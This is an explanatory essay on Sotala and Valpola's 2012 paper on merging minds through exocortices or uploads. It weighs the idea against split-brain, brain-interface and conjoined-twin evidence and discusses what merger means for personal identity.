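# Coalescing Minds: Sotala and Valpola on Joining Brains and Uploads into Group Minds

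## What did Sotala and Valpola propose, and why?

Mind coalescence is a hypothetical process that connects two or more minds so directly that they share information, thought processes or both. In *Coalescing Minds* (2012), Kaj Sotala and Harri Valpola argued that this is possible in principle, between living brains or between software versions of them. They favoured using an exocortex, a prosthetic extension of the brain that works with it as closely as the brain's own parts work together. They expected merging to loosen people's sense of personal identity, and they thought merged minds might outcompete separate ones.

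Sotala was then in the computer science department of the University of Helsinki. Valpola, who supplied the neuroscience, worked on machine learning and theoretical neuroscience at Aalto University and had co-founded a robotics company, ZenRobotics. Sotala had thought that brains differ too much for anything less than a superintelligence to connect them, but talking with Valpola changed his mind. Their paper is the last of seventeen in the *Special Issue on Mind Uploading* (2012) of the International Journal of Machine Consciousness. The others include *Why Uploading Will Not Work* and many papers on how to scan or emulate a single brain.

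The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the safety of advanced AI, lists the paper among its publications, although the authors gave only their universities and Valpola's company as affiliations. This is most likely because MIRI hired Sotala afterward, in late 2012, as a research fellow. It counted both of his papers from the special issue in its output for that year. MIRI was then called the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence and took its present name in 2013, according to the EA Forum's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* entry. Most of Sotala's later work concerns AI risk, but his *Academic Papers* list also includes a 2015 joint talk with Valpola on coalescence and personal identity.

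### Uploads that stay separate

An upload is a hypothetical human mind that has been converted into software. *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds* (Sotala 2012), the paper printed just before *Coalescing Minds*, treats uploads as one kind of digital mind, alongside artificial general intelligence.

In *If Uploads Come First* (1994), the economist Robin Hanson described how researchers might create an upload. They would first learn to model small units of the brain, such as synapses, cells or clusters of cells, well enough to predict how each unit's state changes as it interacts with others. They would then take a real brain apart, record each unit's state and connections, and run the whole model on a computer. If the models of the units were good enough, the computer would respond to a given input as the original brain would have. Hanson compared this to porting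 a program to a new machine, which requires an engineer to understand the program's language but not how the program works. He conceded that some people would doubt that an upload feels anything, but said it would act as if it did. Sotala and Valpola cite a 2008 roadmap in which Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom suggest that uploads may be feasible by the middle of this century.

Much of Hanson's essay works out the consequences of software being easy to copy. A copy starts out identical to the original, and the two diverge as their experiences differ. Hanson imagined families of copies, some very loyal and some constantly fighting. Each member remains an individual who has to earn a living, however alike they are.

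Sotala and Valpola challenge this assumption. They write that in most earlier work, two uploads may hold the same memories because one is a copy of the other, but they have no special means of sharing anything new. If one learns something after the copying, it has to explain it to the other in the ordinary way.

Near the end of his essay, Hanson mentions "merging distinct copies" as something people might manage once they understand the high-level organization of the brain, and he says that the upload era would by then have ended. This order follows from his picture of porting, in which people can copy a brain without understanding it but cannot redesign it. Sotala and Valpola therefore disagree with him largely about how much anyone must understand before joining two minds. They think fairly little is needed, because they expect brain tissue to learn for itself how to use new connections.

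### From the cockpit to the hive mind

Sotala had raised the question three years earlier, before any talk of an exocortex. In a message to a futurist mailing list, *Individualistic upload societies realistic?* (Sotala, 2009), he shared a passage that begins with airline crews, translated from the draft of a book he was writing in Finnish.

Researchers in distributed cognition, the study of thinking that spreads across people and their tools, treat a flight crew as a single information-processing system. When flight control gives the captain a new altitude, the other pilots hear it too and begin to adjust the altitude before the captain has finished the exchange. If the captain cannot make out the words, the co-pilot can repeat them.

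The general argument comes from *Distributed Cognition* (Hollan, Hutchins and Kirsh, 2000). Thinking involves moving information along certain paths and transforming it on the way. If the paths are stable, they reflect some underlying cognitive architecture. Social organization largely determines the paths information takes through a group, so it is itself a form of cognitive architecture.

Sotala added an argument from competition. If societies process information, the most competitive will be those that process it fastest and most efficiently. Brains process it well partly because their parts evolved to exchange information at high bandwidth. Uploads could build similar high-bandwidth links to one another, and competition would give them a reason to. He thought that with enough bandwidth, the participants would probably lose some of their individuality and meld into "hive minds", and that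 ordinary computer programs might meld with them too.

He did not expect this to happen quickly. Each mind might need a custom connection, and tightly linked systems can do each other considerable damage, as computer viruses show. Families of copies would have an early advantage with both problems, because a method that joined two copies would soon work for the rest of the family, and members could trust one another as much as they trust themselves.

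The cockpit studies support only part of this. They show a group working as a unit while its members stay separate people, which Hanson could readily accept. They do not show that a wider channel makes a better group. Hollan and colleagues describe aircraft makers replacing the round airspeed dial with a digital tape display. Pilots had rarely thought of their speed as a number. They had used the layout of the dial to compare their actual speed with the speeds they wanted. The new display still showed the speed, but in a less useful arrangement that lacked the features pilots had relied on.

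The co-pilot can repeat a lost message only because he heard it separately. Two pilots who shared one stream of attention might both miss it. So the step from "information should flow well" to "minds should merge" rests on the comparison with the parts of a brain. In the 2012 paper, Sotala and Valpola leave out the airliners and argue directly from the brain.

### What merged minds would share

In the paper, a coalesced mind is what results when separate minds merge. Physical or software connections, similar to the nerve connections inside each brain, link the brains so that they begin to communicate as if they were parts of the same brain. Eventually, any stored information that one mind can consciously access is also available to the others.

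Sotala and Valpola treat conscious thought separately from the sharing of knowledge. They call a single stream of conscious attention and thought an attentional process. The two halves of a normal brain share one such process. Coalesced minds could also share one, or they could keep several, depending on how engineers connected them. They could therefore vary both in how much knowledge they share and in how many attentional processes they have. For example, two people might pool everything they know and still think their own thoughts.

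| Arrangement | Stored knowledge | Conscious thought |
|---|---|---|
| Light link | The minds exchange information occasionally | Each mind keeps its own stream |
| Teacher linked to student | Knowledge passes gradually to the student | Each mind keeps its own stream |
| Copying of memories | One mind receives what the other knows | The receiver keeps its own way of thinking |
| Shared memory with several streams | Every stream can use all of it | Two or more streams run at once |
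| Full merger | The single mind can use all of it | One stream remains |

"Coalescence" is a strong word for the upper rows of this table. Two people who occasionally exchange information over a neural link have an advanced way to communicate, but nobody would say that either had become someone else. The paper's more startling predictions about identity depend mainly on the lower rows and on copying memories on a very large scale. Someone can therefore accept that the light link is feasible without conceding much about full merger.

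### The economist and the physicist

The paper's main example of a benefit is an economist who has coalesced with a physicist. The combined mind could notice a connection between a phenomenon in economics and one in physics that requires deep knowledge of both fields to see.

Conversation would usually not solve this, because somebody has to choose what to explain. Suppose each of them knows ten thousand facts and techniques. That makes a hundred million pairs of one item from economics and one from physics, of which perhaps a handful matter. The physicist cannot pick out the relevant physics because he does not know the economist's problem in enough depth, and the economist cannot ask for it because he does not know which parts of physics would be useful. They could find the connection by teaching each other their subjects at length, but they would need some reason to think the effort worthwhile,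 and the best reason would be the connection they have not yet found.

With direct access, the economist could draw on the physicist's knowledge without anyone selecting it beforehand, much as a person's own memories come to mind without a deliberate request. Sotala and Valpola conclude that coalesced minds could notice such connections quickly and with little effort.

They are right that conversation takes time and effort, but "quickly and with little effort" is harder to accept. A mind that holds both halves of a connection can still fail to put them together, even when it has known both for years. The paper itself gives a reason for caution a few lines later, when it cites work by Daniel Simons and Christopher Chabris on how attention to one thing blinds people to another. Someone following a bouncing basketball may miss a man in a gorilla suit who walks through the game. People can likewise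 overlook the relevance of an equation they already know. Coalescing gives the economist a chance of being reminded of one field while thinking about the other, without anyone else's prompting. Someone who has spent some years studying both fields already has that chance, and seems a fairer comparison than two strangers in conversation.

The benefit in the example also requires much less than full merger. The economist would get it if he received the physicist's knowledge and kept his own train of thought, as in the third row of the table.

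### Other reasons to merge

Some of the other motives require a closer union. A person can follow only one conscious train of thought at a time, so someone who wanted several might copy himself and then coalesce with the copy while keeping both trains of thought running. A group with a common goal might merge so that no member could leave the work to the rest. A teacher lightly linked to a student could pass on knowledge gradually, and copying memories would make learning even faster.

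People without such a project might coalesce out of curiosity. Someone with a weak visual imagination might want to know what a strong one feels like, and Sotala and Valpola even suggest a partial merger with an octopus, though they call this very speculative. Lovers or close friends might coalesce to express loyalty, and parents might link to their children to pass on their experience and values. Others who don't want to merge might still let strangers copy parts of what they know, out of altruism.

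These wishes do not all require the same arrangement. Someone who wants to think several thoughts at once needs a merger that preserves separate streams of thought. Lovers presumably want the other person to be there afterwards, and a full merger into one stream would leave no other person. For most of the personal motives, a link that people can switch off seems better.

### What the paper claims

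Sotala and Valpola aim to show that coalescence and exocortices are possible in principle. They acknowledge that their argument "glosses over many implementation details and empirical questions", and say that a full treatment would overwhelm the reader with neuroscience. One reader of a draft thought it greatly simplified the neuroscience, and worried about damage from wrongly matched neurons and about the psychological effects of having one's brain rewired and then cut apart again. Sotala answered that the paper was mostly meant to introduce the idea, and that the details were for later work. The published version groups such problems under "general integration difficulties" and ends with thirteen open questions, including how to make the connections small enough, whether two merged minds could split again, and whether the long-run outcomes are desirable at all.

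Most people who think that minds depend on brain activity could accept that joining minds is possible in principle. But Sotala and Valpola also say that exocortices are a plausible development "in the foreseeable future", and that their proposal looks much more feasible than some routes to uploading, such as using nanoprobes to map the activity of neurons. These engineering claims depend on details that the paper leaves out.

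The paper describes three ways to join minds. The first connects two brains directly, much as the corpus callosum, a bundle of 200 to 250 million nerve fibres, connects the two halves of one brain. The second gives each person an exocortex, lets brain and device grow together, and then connects the devices. The third uploads both people and then adds the connections in software, where a link between two people's neurons might be no different from a link between two neurons of the same person. Sotala and Valpola suspect that a physical exocortex will arrive before full uploading, since researchers are already developing brain prostheses for medical reasons.

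## Could an exocortex join two brains into one mind?

Sotala and Valpola thought the easiest way to join two minds would be to wire the brains together directly, but they preferred the exocortex because they expected a direct link to produce a less useful merger.

Sotala and Valpola argue that a biological brain can support only one conscious attentional process. If two streams of thought ran in the same cortex, the neurons active in one would inhibit those active in the other. Two directly linked brains would therefore settle into a single stream that could draw on the knowledge in both. Cutting the link would probably restore two minds, each keeping only as much of the other's knowledge as had crossed over while they were linked. An economist and a physicist linked for an afternoon might retain little of each other's subject.

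An exocortex could avoid this by separating learning from thinking, which a brain combines. Sotala and Valpola drew this distinction in their 2015 talk. Learning makes lasting changes to the strength of synapses, the junctions between neurons, and thinking is a brief pattern of neurons firing. Minds that share synaptic changes have the same memories, while minds that share firing have one conscious process. An engineered device could run several patterns of firing without interference between them, and all of them could use and update the same synapses.

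Adding up the synaptic changes from two streams makes sense only if both streams run on the same network, a problem Sotala and Valpola do not discuss. Two people's brains have no synapses in common, so their changes cannot be added together. The shared memory would include only what each person had already moved into the device, so the arrangement depends on getting memories out of the brain.

Sotala and Valpola expect a brain and its exocortex to need months or even years to integrate, about as long as recovery from a brain injury. After that, two people might connect quickly if both devices had learned a standard interface. As the wearer's cortex aged, the exocortex could take over more of its work. The wearer would then be only a partial upload, because the parts of the brain outside the cortex would need their own replacements.

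Uploading both people first would remove the need for tiny connectors, and a reader of the 2011 draft thought the paper should perhaps start with uploading. Sotala had responded to this reader's doubts about wiring by saying that such problems could probably be overcome eventually, and the reader replied that the same was true of uploading. That seems right, so the case for the exocortex has to be that medical demand will bring it sooner.

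### What the cortex would have to be like

The proposal rests on three assumptions: the whole cortex runs variations of one algorithm, attention works by biased competition, and the cortex can move information from one area to another.

If there is one algorithm, engineers can copy one kind of circuit instead of hundreds. Neuroscientists disagree about whether cortical circuits are basically alike, and Sotala and Valpola cite both sides. They argue for likeness on the ground that most areas seem able to process any kind of information. Their best evidence comes from Mriganka Sur's laboratory, which rerouted signals from the eyes to the part of the brain that normally handles hearing. The auditory cortex then developed visual representations. Sotala and Valpola describe the animals as kittens, but Sur's group is known for doing this in ferrets. (A young ferret is a kit, which may explain the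 slip.)

They add that adults can do something similar, and that a visual display on the tongue tickles at first but comes to feel like seeing. The 2009 study they cite doesn't support this. As its title shows, it is about using tongue stimulation to keep the head steady without vision. Other researchers have sent camera images to the tongue, which gives the claim some support.

Age is the larger difficulty. The ferrets were newborn, and in another cited experiment, the mice that gained a new form of colour vision from an added gene had carried it from birth. Sotala and Valpola note that an adult who loses the brain's colour area stays colour-blind, whereas a young child most likely would not. The first people to wear an exocortex would presumably be adults. Sotala and Valpola suggest that the device could stay plastic and do much of the adapting. That would help it read an adult cortex,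 but the cortex would still have to make sense of the signals it sent back. The closest they come to a test is an experiment in which rats learned to control the output of their motor cortex using feedback that electrodes delivered to their visual cortex.

Biased competition is a model of attention in which rival representations compete within each brain area and signals from other areas help decide the winner. Suppose someone in a dim room sees a shape that could be a cat or a cushion. If another brain area is already representing a purr, its sideways connections favour "cat", and "cat" wins in the visual area. The visual area's signals then favour "cat" in other areas, and soon many areas represent the same animal. Sotala and Valpola take this convergence to be the attentional process.

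Sotala and Valpola link what people notice and remember to how far activity spreads across the cortex. A stimulus too weak to influence neighbouring areas stays subliminal. If it influences only some of them, the person can report it if asked immediately but otherwise forgets it. Only activity that spreads across the cortex enters long-term memory. An exocortex would therefore become part of the mind if it followed the same rules and had enough connections for the brain and exocortex to influence which signals win the competition in each other. The connections would be meaningless at first, because each area has to learn from experience what the signals from other areas predict.

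Some anatomical evidence supports this. *Qualitative and quantitative analysis of the callosal projections*, a study of macaque brains, quotes a proposal that callosal fibres can drive their targets when they act together with other inputs, which is roughly the role biased competition gives them. But Robert Desimone and John Duncan introduced that model in 1995 to explain selective visual attention. It explains well how two connected networks could come to represent the same object, but leaves open whether they would then be one conscious subject. Links within the cortex also cannot be all that unifies attention. De Haan, Corballis and colleagues (2020) report in *Split-Brain* that some attentional effects, such as cueing, still seem to work across the hemispheres after surgeons have cut the callosum, while visual search can run separately on each side.

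The evidence that the cortex can move memories is the weakest. Sotala and Valpola note that new memories form in the hippocampus and gradually consolidate in the cortex. They cite a mouse study in which blocking one set of hippocampal synapses impaired spatial learning but neither consolidation nor recall. The study did not track a memory into the cortex. They also cite mammals that sleep with one hemisphere at a time, in which the sleeping half learns of events only once both halves have been awake together, and a man who held a white-collar job despite having lost much of his brain tissue. In every case, the memories or functions stay within one brain and use pathways that grew there. Sotala and Valpola leave open how much knowledge can pass to a new exocortex. Another open question is whether knowledge could pass without the person's goals.

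### Running the split-brain operation backwards

Surgeons sometimes sever the corpus callosum, which connects the brain's hemispheres, to control severe epilepsy. Sotala and Valpola describe the result as two conscious minds, one in each hemisphere, with separate knowledge, preferences and attention. This is their main reason for expecting a direct link between two brains to unite their minds.

Even if Sotala and Valpola are right about split-brain surgery, it does not follow that connecting two brains would make them one mind. The two hemispheres share a body and a brainstem, and the fibres between them found their places as both sides developed. Two brains that developed separately would have no common code for their signals, so a connection alone would not let them communicate. Sotala and Valpola partly concede this when they say that a cortex has to learn what its connections mean.

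Researchers also dispute whether the surgery creates two minds. The classic evidence that it does includes a patient known as Joe, who saw the word "Texas" to the left of his gaze, where only his right hemisphere could process it. His left hand, which that hemisphere controls, drew a cowboy hat. Joe couldn't explain why, because his speech was controlled by his left hemisphere, which hadn't processed the word.

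*Split brain* (Pinto and colleagues, 2017) reported a different result in two patients. As in earlier work, the patients could not compare things across the midline of their vision. But they recognized objects anywhere in view well above chance, whether they answered with the left hand, the right hand or in words. This held even when they were confident of their answers. Pinto and colleagues concluded that the operation divides perception but leaves one conscious perceiver. A 2020 review by de Haan and colleagues, who include researchers from both sides of the debate, judged the evidence insufficient to decide. The patients might be passing information through intact pathways below the cortex, each hemisphere might partly control the arm on its own side, or one hemisphere might be cueing the other with small movements of the eyes or face.

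The newest patients had their surgery in Germany. Bekir, Hopf and colleagues (2025), in *No disconnection syndrome after near-complete callosotomy*, tested three people whose corpus callosum had been cut completely and a man, BT, who still had about a centimetre of his. According to Fernandez (2025), in *New findings in split-brain science*, BT's surgeon had stopped early because an artery was becoming congested. In one test the experimenter touched a blindfolded patient's finger, and the patient indicated either the same place or the matching place on the other hand. BT got 10 out of 10 right both on the same hand and across hands. TJ, a woman with a complete cut, got 26 out of 26 on the same hand but 4 out of 30 across hands. When she held an object in her left hand, she insisted she felt nothing there.

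Bekir and colleagues expected BT to pass only the visual tests, because the fibres he kept, at the back of the callosum, mainly serve vision, but he showed no disconnection on any test. Some comparisons are very small, though. BT named four of five objects in his left hand, which counted as connected, while a patient with a complete cut named three, which counted as disconnected. The results for touch are much more convincing.

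The two camps met again in March 2026 at a symposium whose abstracts appear in the Cognitive Neuroscience Society's *Network Integrity and Disconnection Syndromes* (2026). Michael Miller, who led the work on the German patients, reported that some of them had repeated Pinto's task with eye tracking and had shown no sign of unified control. Edward de Haan defended the earlier findings, but a little more cautiously than in 2017, when he and Pinto had written that the operation "does not create" two conscious perceivers. He now wrote that it "does not necessarily create" two conscious agents.

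If de Haan is right, a person can lose every callosal fibre and remain one mind, so there is little reason to think that an artificial callosum would turn two people into one. If Miller is right, cutting the callosum can divide a mind, as Sotala and Valpola assume, but they still need an argument that connecting two brains would join two minds.

The patient BT is the best support for Sotala and Valpola's idea to appear since 2012. Santander, Bekir and colleagues scanned six patients' brains at rest in *Full interhemispheric integration sustained by a fraction of posterior callosal fibers*. *A severed brain reveals an astonishing power to reroute communication* (Petrova, 2025) describes the comparison with 100 healthy adults. In the four patients with complete cuts, the two hemispheres' activity was largely independent. BT had lost about 90 per cent of his corpus callosum, yet his hemispheres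 were nearly as well coordinated as a healthy person's. Miller's team thinks BT's brain rerouted communication between them in the six years after surgery. That would fit the case of an earlier patient with a similar remnant, who showed some disconnection when tested within six months of surgery.

If that is right, an adult brain can learn to send many kinds of information through a narrow link that used to carry mostly one kind. An exocortex would depend on this ability. But BT was 22 when he had the operation, and his hemispheres had been adjusting to each other all his life, whereas two strangers' brains would have no such history. People born without a callosum often show no disconnection syndrome either, which suggests that the hemispheres' growing up together may matter more than the callosum itself.

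The neuroscientist Christof Koch does defend the reverse step. He relies on integrated information theory, which holds that a mind exists wherever Φ, a measure of how strongly the parts of a system affect one another as a whole, is at its maximum. As a surgeon cuts the callosum, at some point each hemisphere should have a higher Φ than the two together, and one mind becomes two. Koch said in an interview with Mind Matters (2025) that if enough fibres were added between two people, both would abruptly disappear at some threshold and one mind with four hemispheres would take their place. That would rule out the gradual deepening that Sotala and Valpola describe, but it depends on integrated information theory. De Haan and colleagues explain that recurrent processing theory allows a mind to stay unified without integrating its information. On that theory, no number of fibres would settle whether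 two minds had become one.

### Counting the connections

Sotala and Valpola guess that a merger would take about as many connections as the corpus callosum has, "probably at least millions". In the 2015 talk they say a thousand would be too few and 100 million would be enough. For comparison, they cite a 2006 implant with 96 electrodes that let a paralysed man control devices and a robotic hand by thought.

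| Link | Electrodes or fibres |
|---|---|
| Cochlear implant | 16–22 |
| 2006 implant for controlling devices | 96 |
| Neuralink and Precision Neuroscience implants, 2024–25 | 1,024 |
| Lowest estimate for a merger | at least 1 million |
| BT's remaining callosum, if fibres are evenly spread | 20–25 million |
| Rhesus monkey's callosum | 56 million |
| Number the 2015 talk considers enough | 100 million |
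| Human callosum | 200–250 million |

The 2006 implant would have needed about 10,000 times as many connections to reach a million, and at least two million times as many to match a human callosum. Neuralink, which began implanting its device in people in 2024, and Precision Neuroscience, whose electrode film US regulators cleared for temporary use in 2025, have both reached 1,024 electrodes, roughly a tenfold gain in 18 years. Another thousandfold gain at the same pace would take more than fifty years. Two data points are weak evidence of a trend, and engineers may well speed up, but fifty years is well beyond what most people would understand by the "foreseeable future".

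Sotala and Valpola call the problem "merely one of scaling up and improving current techniques", but the electrode counts make it look easier than it is. The 2006 implant only read signals, while a merger needs devices that read and write at both ends. An electrode also picks up or stimulates whatever neurons are nearby, whereas a callosal fibre runs from one neuron to particular targets. But a cochlear implant lets many people understand speech with about twenty electrodes, because it feeds a nerve that the brain can already use, so a link between brains could be very useful long before it merged two minds.

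### The Hogan twins and BrainNet

Koch's interviewer objected that nature had already joined two brains. The New York Times' *Could Conjoined Twins Share a Mind* reported that Krista and Tatiana Hogan, Canadian twins joined at the head, have what their neurosurgeon calls a thalamic bridge. The thalamus is a hub deep in the brain that relays sensory information. Zohny and Savulescu (2024) write in *When Two Become One* that each twin can report what the other's eyes see and point to where someone is touching the other's body. Krista dislikes certain foods when Tatiana eats them. Each twin can move some of the limbs that the other's brain controls. The twins also say they talk to each other silently, though Zohny and Savulescu know of no test of this.

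Everyone around the twins treats them as two people. The philosopher Tom Cochrane argues in *A case of shared consciousness* (2020) that they most likely share some experiences but remain distinct subjects. He concedes that no practical experiment can show this directly.

The twins' brains have been linked since before birth and have not merged, which suggests that connecting two brains is not enough to merge them. This is less of a problem for Sotala and Valpola, because a bridge between thalamuses mostly gives two cortexes some of the same input. Under biased competition, each cortex could then select from that shared input separately, with little direct influence from the other on which signal wins. Nobody has reported how many fibres the bridge contains, so we can't use the twins to test a threshold for merging. They are good evidence that a light link is possible, at least between brains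 that grow up with one.

Brain-to-brain interfaces, which pass signals from one brain to another without using the senses in the ordinary way, have achieved far less. *Merging Minds* (Lyreskog, Zohny and colleagues, 2023) describes the best-known human experiment, BrainNet, from 2019. Two people watched a game like Tetris and decided whether a falling block needed rotating. Electrodes on their scalps picked up each decision, and a magnetic coil delivered it to the visual cortex of a third person, who could not see the screen. The third person then used scalp electrodes to choose whether to rotate the block. The senders saw the choice and could send a correction.

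Five groups of three people tested BrainNet and averaged 81 per cent accuracy, where guessing would have given 50. But each sender transmitted only a single yes or no per round. The receiver got at most four answers for each block, as the presence or absence of a flash of light, and had to learn beforehand what a flash meant. Saying "turn it" aloud would have worked better. The experiment shows that a message can get from one brain to another by an unusual route, but it has almost no bearing on whether two cortexes could share a thought.

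### Which fibre goes where

Counting fibres also ignores where they go. *Mindmelding*, an earlier thought experiment, involved running fibres from one person's brain to another's and matching each to its nearest equivalent, along with many of the connections between thalamus and cortex. Sotala and Valpola hope to avoid most of this matching by letting the tissue learn.

The reader of the 2011 draft who asked about uploading doubted that this would be enough. The link between the hemispheres might have a pattern that engineers could not easily reproduce, and without it a merger might need many more connections. Millions of wires would also compete for the same space inside the skull. And when the cortex shifts a function elsewhere, it presumably changes some of its own connections, so the artificial ones might have to change too. Sotala said he was unsure about these points, but they seemed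 like problems people could eventually overcome, and he would see whether Valpola had a comment. The published paper discusses the size of the connectors but not their pattern.

The same reader wondered whether a brain that could adapt to all this would stop at a partial merger or keep merging uncontrollably. Sotala thought a runaway merger unlikely, because a child's brain takes years to integrate its own parts. For two people with exocortices, he said, the outcome would depend on the bandwidth and on whether they stayed connected. That is reasonable, but a slow merger could still go too far. A couple who kept a low-bandwidth link running for ten years might end up much more deeply merged than they had agreed to.

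The reader also suggested that if doctors could temporarily block communication between a volunteer's hemispheres and then restore it, the volunteer might be able to describe what it is like for two streams of thought to become one. Sotala did not think anyone had tried this. Reuniting the hemispheres would be far easier than joining the brains of strangers, because the hemispheres are already adapted to each other's signals. A failure to reunite them would therefore be strong evidence against the idea that two brains could be joined into one mind.

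## Who exists after two minds merge?

If surgeons reconnected a patient's hemispheres, hardly anyone would doubt that the patient still existed, but if two strangers' minds merged, it would be much less clear who existed afterward.

Sotala and Valpola imagine two men, Albert and Bob, who coalesce into a single mind called Albob. They consider theories on which psychological continuity, an overlapping chain of memories, intentions and traits, makes someone the same person over time. On some versions, Albob is both Albert and Bob. A few of these require him to keep both men's original thought processes, while others require only that he have both sets of memories. On other versions, continuity makes someone the same person only if nobody else shares it. Albob may then be a new person, in which case Albert and Bob no longer exist.

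The first answer leads to a contradiction. If Albert and Bob are each the same person as Albob, then Albert is the same person as Bob. But they were two men, and one could have been asleep while the other was at work. We could avoid the contradiction by deciding that Albob is Albert and not Bob, but if both men contributed equally, there is no reason to choose Albert.

Uzquiano, in *Survival and Identity*, describes a view that comes close to letting both men survive the merger. A person is a series of stages, and two people can share some of their stages, much as two roads can share a stretch of tarmac. Albert and Bob are then different people whose later stages coincide. If we count people by their stages at a given moment, there are two before the merger and one after it. The view is stranger when someone splits in two, because the number of people in a room today can depend on an operation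 next year. With a merger the number depends only on the past, though it is still odd that Albob speaks for two men when he says "I".

The other solution is to rule out shared continuity. In *Personal Identity*, the philosopher Derek Parfit (1971) sketched such a rule. An earlier and a later person are the same if they are psychologically continuous and nobody else alive at the same time as either one is continuous with the other. Bob was alive at the same time as Albert and is continuous with Albob, so Albert and Albob don't meet the second condition.

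The rule gives an odd result, though. Suppose an engineer gave Albert an equally large stock of invented memories and traits. This might change him just as much as merging with Bob, but he would have no rival, so he would count as surviving. It is hard to see why his survival should depend on whether his new memories once belonged to someone else.

### Parfit's floating voter

Parfit himself concluded that identity is not what people should care about. His argument, which he restated in a reply to a critic (Parfit 1993), is that if a person divided into two, his relation to each of the resulting people would contain everything that matters in survival, even though he could not be identical to both.

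Merging, which Parfit called fusion, is the reverse case. In his example, two people's bodies grow into one while the people are unconscious, and one person wakes up. This person can have all the memories of both. Parfit called them q-memories, which are like memories except that someone else may have had the original experience. A person who knew he had other people's q-memories would stop assuming that he had done whatever he seemed to remember doing. He would think something like "Someone, probably I, did that" and might have to work out who it was.

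Sotala and Valpola expect Albob to feel like both men whichever theory is right, because he will remember doing what each of them did. He probably would, but if Parfit is right about q-memories, this feeling isn't evidence that he was both men.

Desires are harder to combine than memories. In Parfit's example, he likes the architect Palladio and intends to visit Venice, while the person he fuses with likes the painter Giotto and intends to visit Padua. The resulting person can have both tastes and make both trips. But Parfit also hates red hair and always votes Labour, while the other person loves red hair and always votes Conservative. If these attitudes are equally strong, they cancel out, and the resulting person is a floating voter who is indifferent to red hair.

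Parfit accepted that some people would regard fusion as death, but he gave two reasons against that view. Many people welcome treatments that change their characteristics and desires, and only the "very self-satisfied" would think of such changes as dying. People could also choose a partner for fusion as carefully as they choose a spouse, perhaps after a "trial fusion". He concluded that fusion is neither clearly survival nor clearly a failure to survive, so what matters in survival can come in degrees.

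These comparisons work best when the two people are already alike. A treatment usually changes a few traits, whereas fusion with someone very different could change most of them. Someone who marries badly can also still object and leave, but if a Labour supporter is fused into a floating voter, no Labour supporter remains to object.

### How much of Albert is left

Even if people can survive a merger in part, there may be a minimum below which they no longer exist. Michael Cerullo, who argues that people could survive uploading, holds that consciousness continues from an earlier mind to a later one if the later mind contains at least half of the earlier one's psychological structure. He chose half because people who lose one hemisphere of the brain seem to remain themselves. The alternative is to drop the threshold and say only what fraction of the earlier mind survives, which fits Parfit's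 view that what matters in survival comes in degrees.

The fraction measures how much of Albert is retained, not how much of Albob comes from him. If a merger keeps 90 per cent of each man, Albert makes up about half of Albob, but 90 per cent of him is still there. The same is true of Bob, so both men pass. If a hundred people merged on these terms, each would make up about a hundredth of the result, and all of them would pass.

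Cerullo would not have to conclude that Albert was Bob, because he allows one consciousness to continue in several minds and so gives up the usual logic of identity. But he defined his criterion only for cases where the later mind contains nothing from anyone else, which excludes mergers.

A series of mergers is a harder case. Suppose that Albob merges with a third person, then a fourth, then a fifth. Counting the one that created Albob, there are four mergers, and each keeps 80 per cent of the mind that enters it, including 80 per cent of what remained of Albert. Each new mind easily passes the half test when compared with the one before it. Compared with the original Albert, though, the four minds retain 80, 64, 51 and 41 per cent (0.8⁴ ≈ 0.41).

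If half is a real threshold, Albert's consciousness continues into the third mind, and the third mind's consciousness continues into the fourth, but Albert's does not. That makes no sense for a stream of consciousness that never stopped. We could instead require only that each merger meet the threshold. Albert would then continue through any number of mergers, even though only about 1 per cent of him would be left after twenty.

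Parfit (1984) dealt with a similar problem in *Reasons and Persons*. He called an earlier and a later person strongly connected if they have at least half as many direct psychological links as nearly everyone has from one day to the next. He was strongly connected to himself the day before, but not to himself twenty years earlier, so strong connectedness can't be what makes someone the same person over time. A chain of strong connections could be, but he thought the direct connections were more important.

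Parfit also gave an argument that supports the view that survival is a matter of degree. He imagined a series of operations in which surgeons replace more and more of his cells, until the result is a replica of Greta Garbo. It is hard to believe that a few cells could make the difference between his living and dying. Parfit thought that in the middle of the series, the question "Would it be me?" has no answer to discover. He compared it to asking whether a club that stopped meeting and started again years later is the same club.

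Degrees of survival remove the sudden jump at one half, but nobody knows how to measure 41 per cent of a person. Forgetting most of one's schooldays is presumably a smaller loss than ceasing to love one's children, even if the schooldays take up more memory. Memories and traits can survive in part, but Cerullo was asking about consciousness, and it is unclear what the figure would mean there. If someone planned to torture the fourth mind, Albert would want to know whether he would feel it. "41 per cent" could mean a weaker pain or a smaller chance of pain, and neither seems right.

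### Sharing an experience and staying two people

Albert and Bob might share experiences without becoming Albob. William Hirstein explores this possibility in his book *Mindmelding*, which Sotala reviewed in *Book review*. Hirstein thinks the temporal lobes, at the sides of the brain, hold the final version of a conscious experience, after the brain has simplified sensory input. The prefrontal cortex, at the front, contains the executive processes that use this version to plan and decide. Thick bundles of fibres connect the two. If engineers ran similar connections from Albert's temporal lobes to Bob's prefrontal cortex, both men could have Albert's experience at once.

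Hirstein identifies the self with the executive processes, so on his view two selves would remain. Bob might see what Albert sees and still decide for himself what to do about it. Counting selves this way differs from counting them by memory. Two people could pool all their memories, and Hirstein could still count two selves if each kept separate executive processes.

### Minds without a definite number

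Engineers could presumably build links of every strength between Hirstein's, which leaves two people, and a full merger, which leaves one. Schwitzgebel and Nelson (2023) argue in *Introspection in Group Minds, Disunities of Consciousness, and Indiscrete Persons* that some of the resulting systems would have no definite number of minds.

Their example comes from Ann Leckie's novel *Ancillary Justice*. A computer called Aleph orbits a planet and is in constant contact with 200 robots on the surface. There is one mind if Aleph does all the thinking, and there are 201 if Aleph and the robots each think for themselves and exchange brief messages. The interesting cases lie between these. Suppose sixteen robots judge a field of flowers to be half blue, and four judge it to be 70 per cent blue. Aleph might adopt the majority's figure or take the average, 54 per cent, and send it back to the robots,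 which might revise their own figures or compromise. If a robot plans to pick one flower and Aleph plans for it to pick another, the robot follows the stronger plan, whether that plan began with Aleph or with the robot.

When merged minds make a decision, it could be one mind deciding or many minds conferring. Schwitzgebel and Nelson think that at some levels of connection it would be neither. In their example, two minds are joined gradually. There are clearly two minds at the start and one at the end, but it would be surprising if a single extra connection turned two minds into one.

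Schwitzgebel and Nelson accept that a gradually merging mind might change suddenly at some point, as cooling water does when it freezes. But they see no reason to think that this would happen in every possible design, or that the sudden change would always come just where the number of minds changes.

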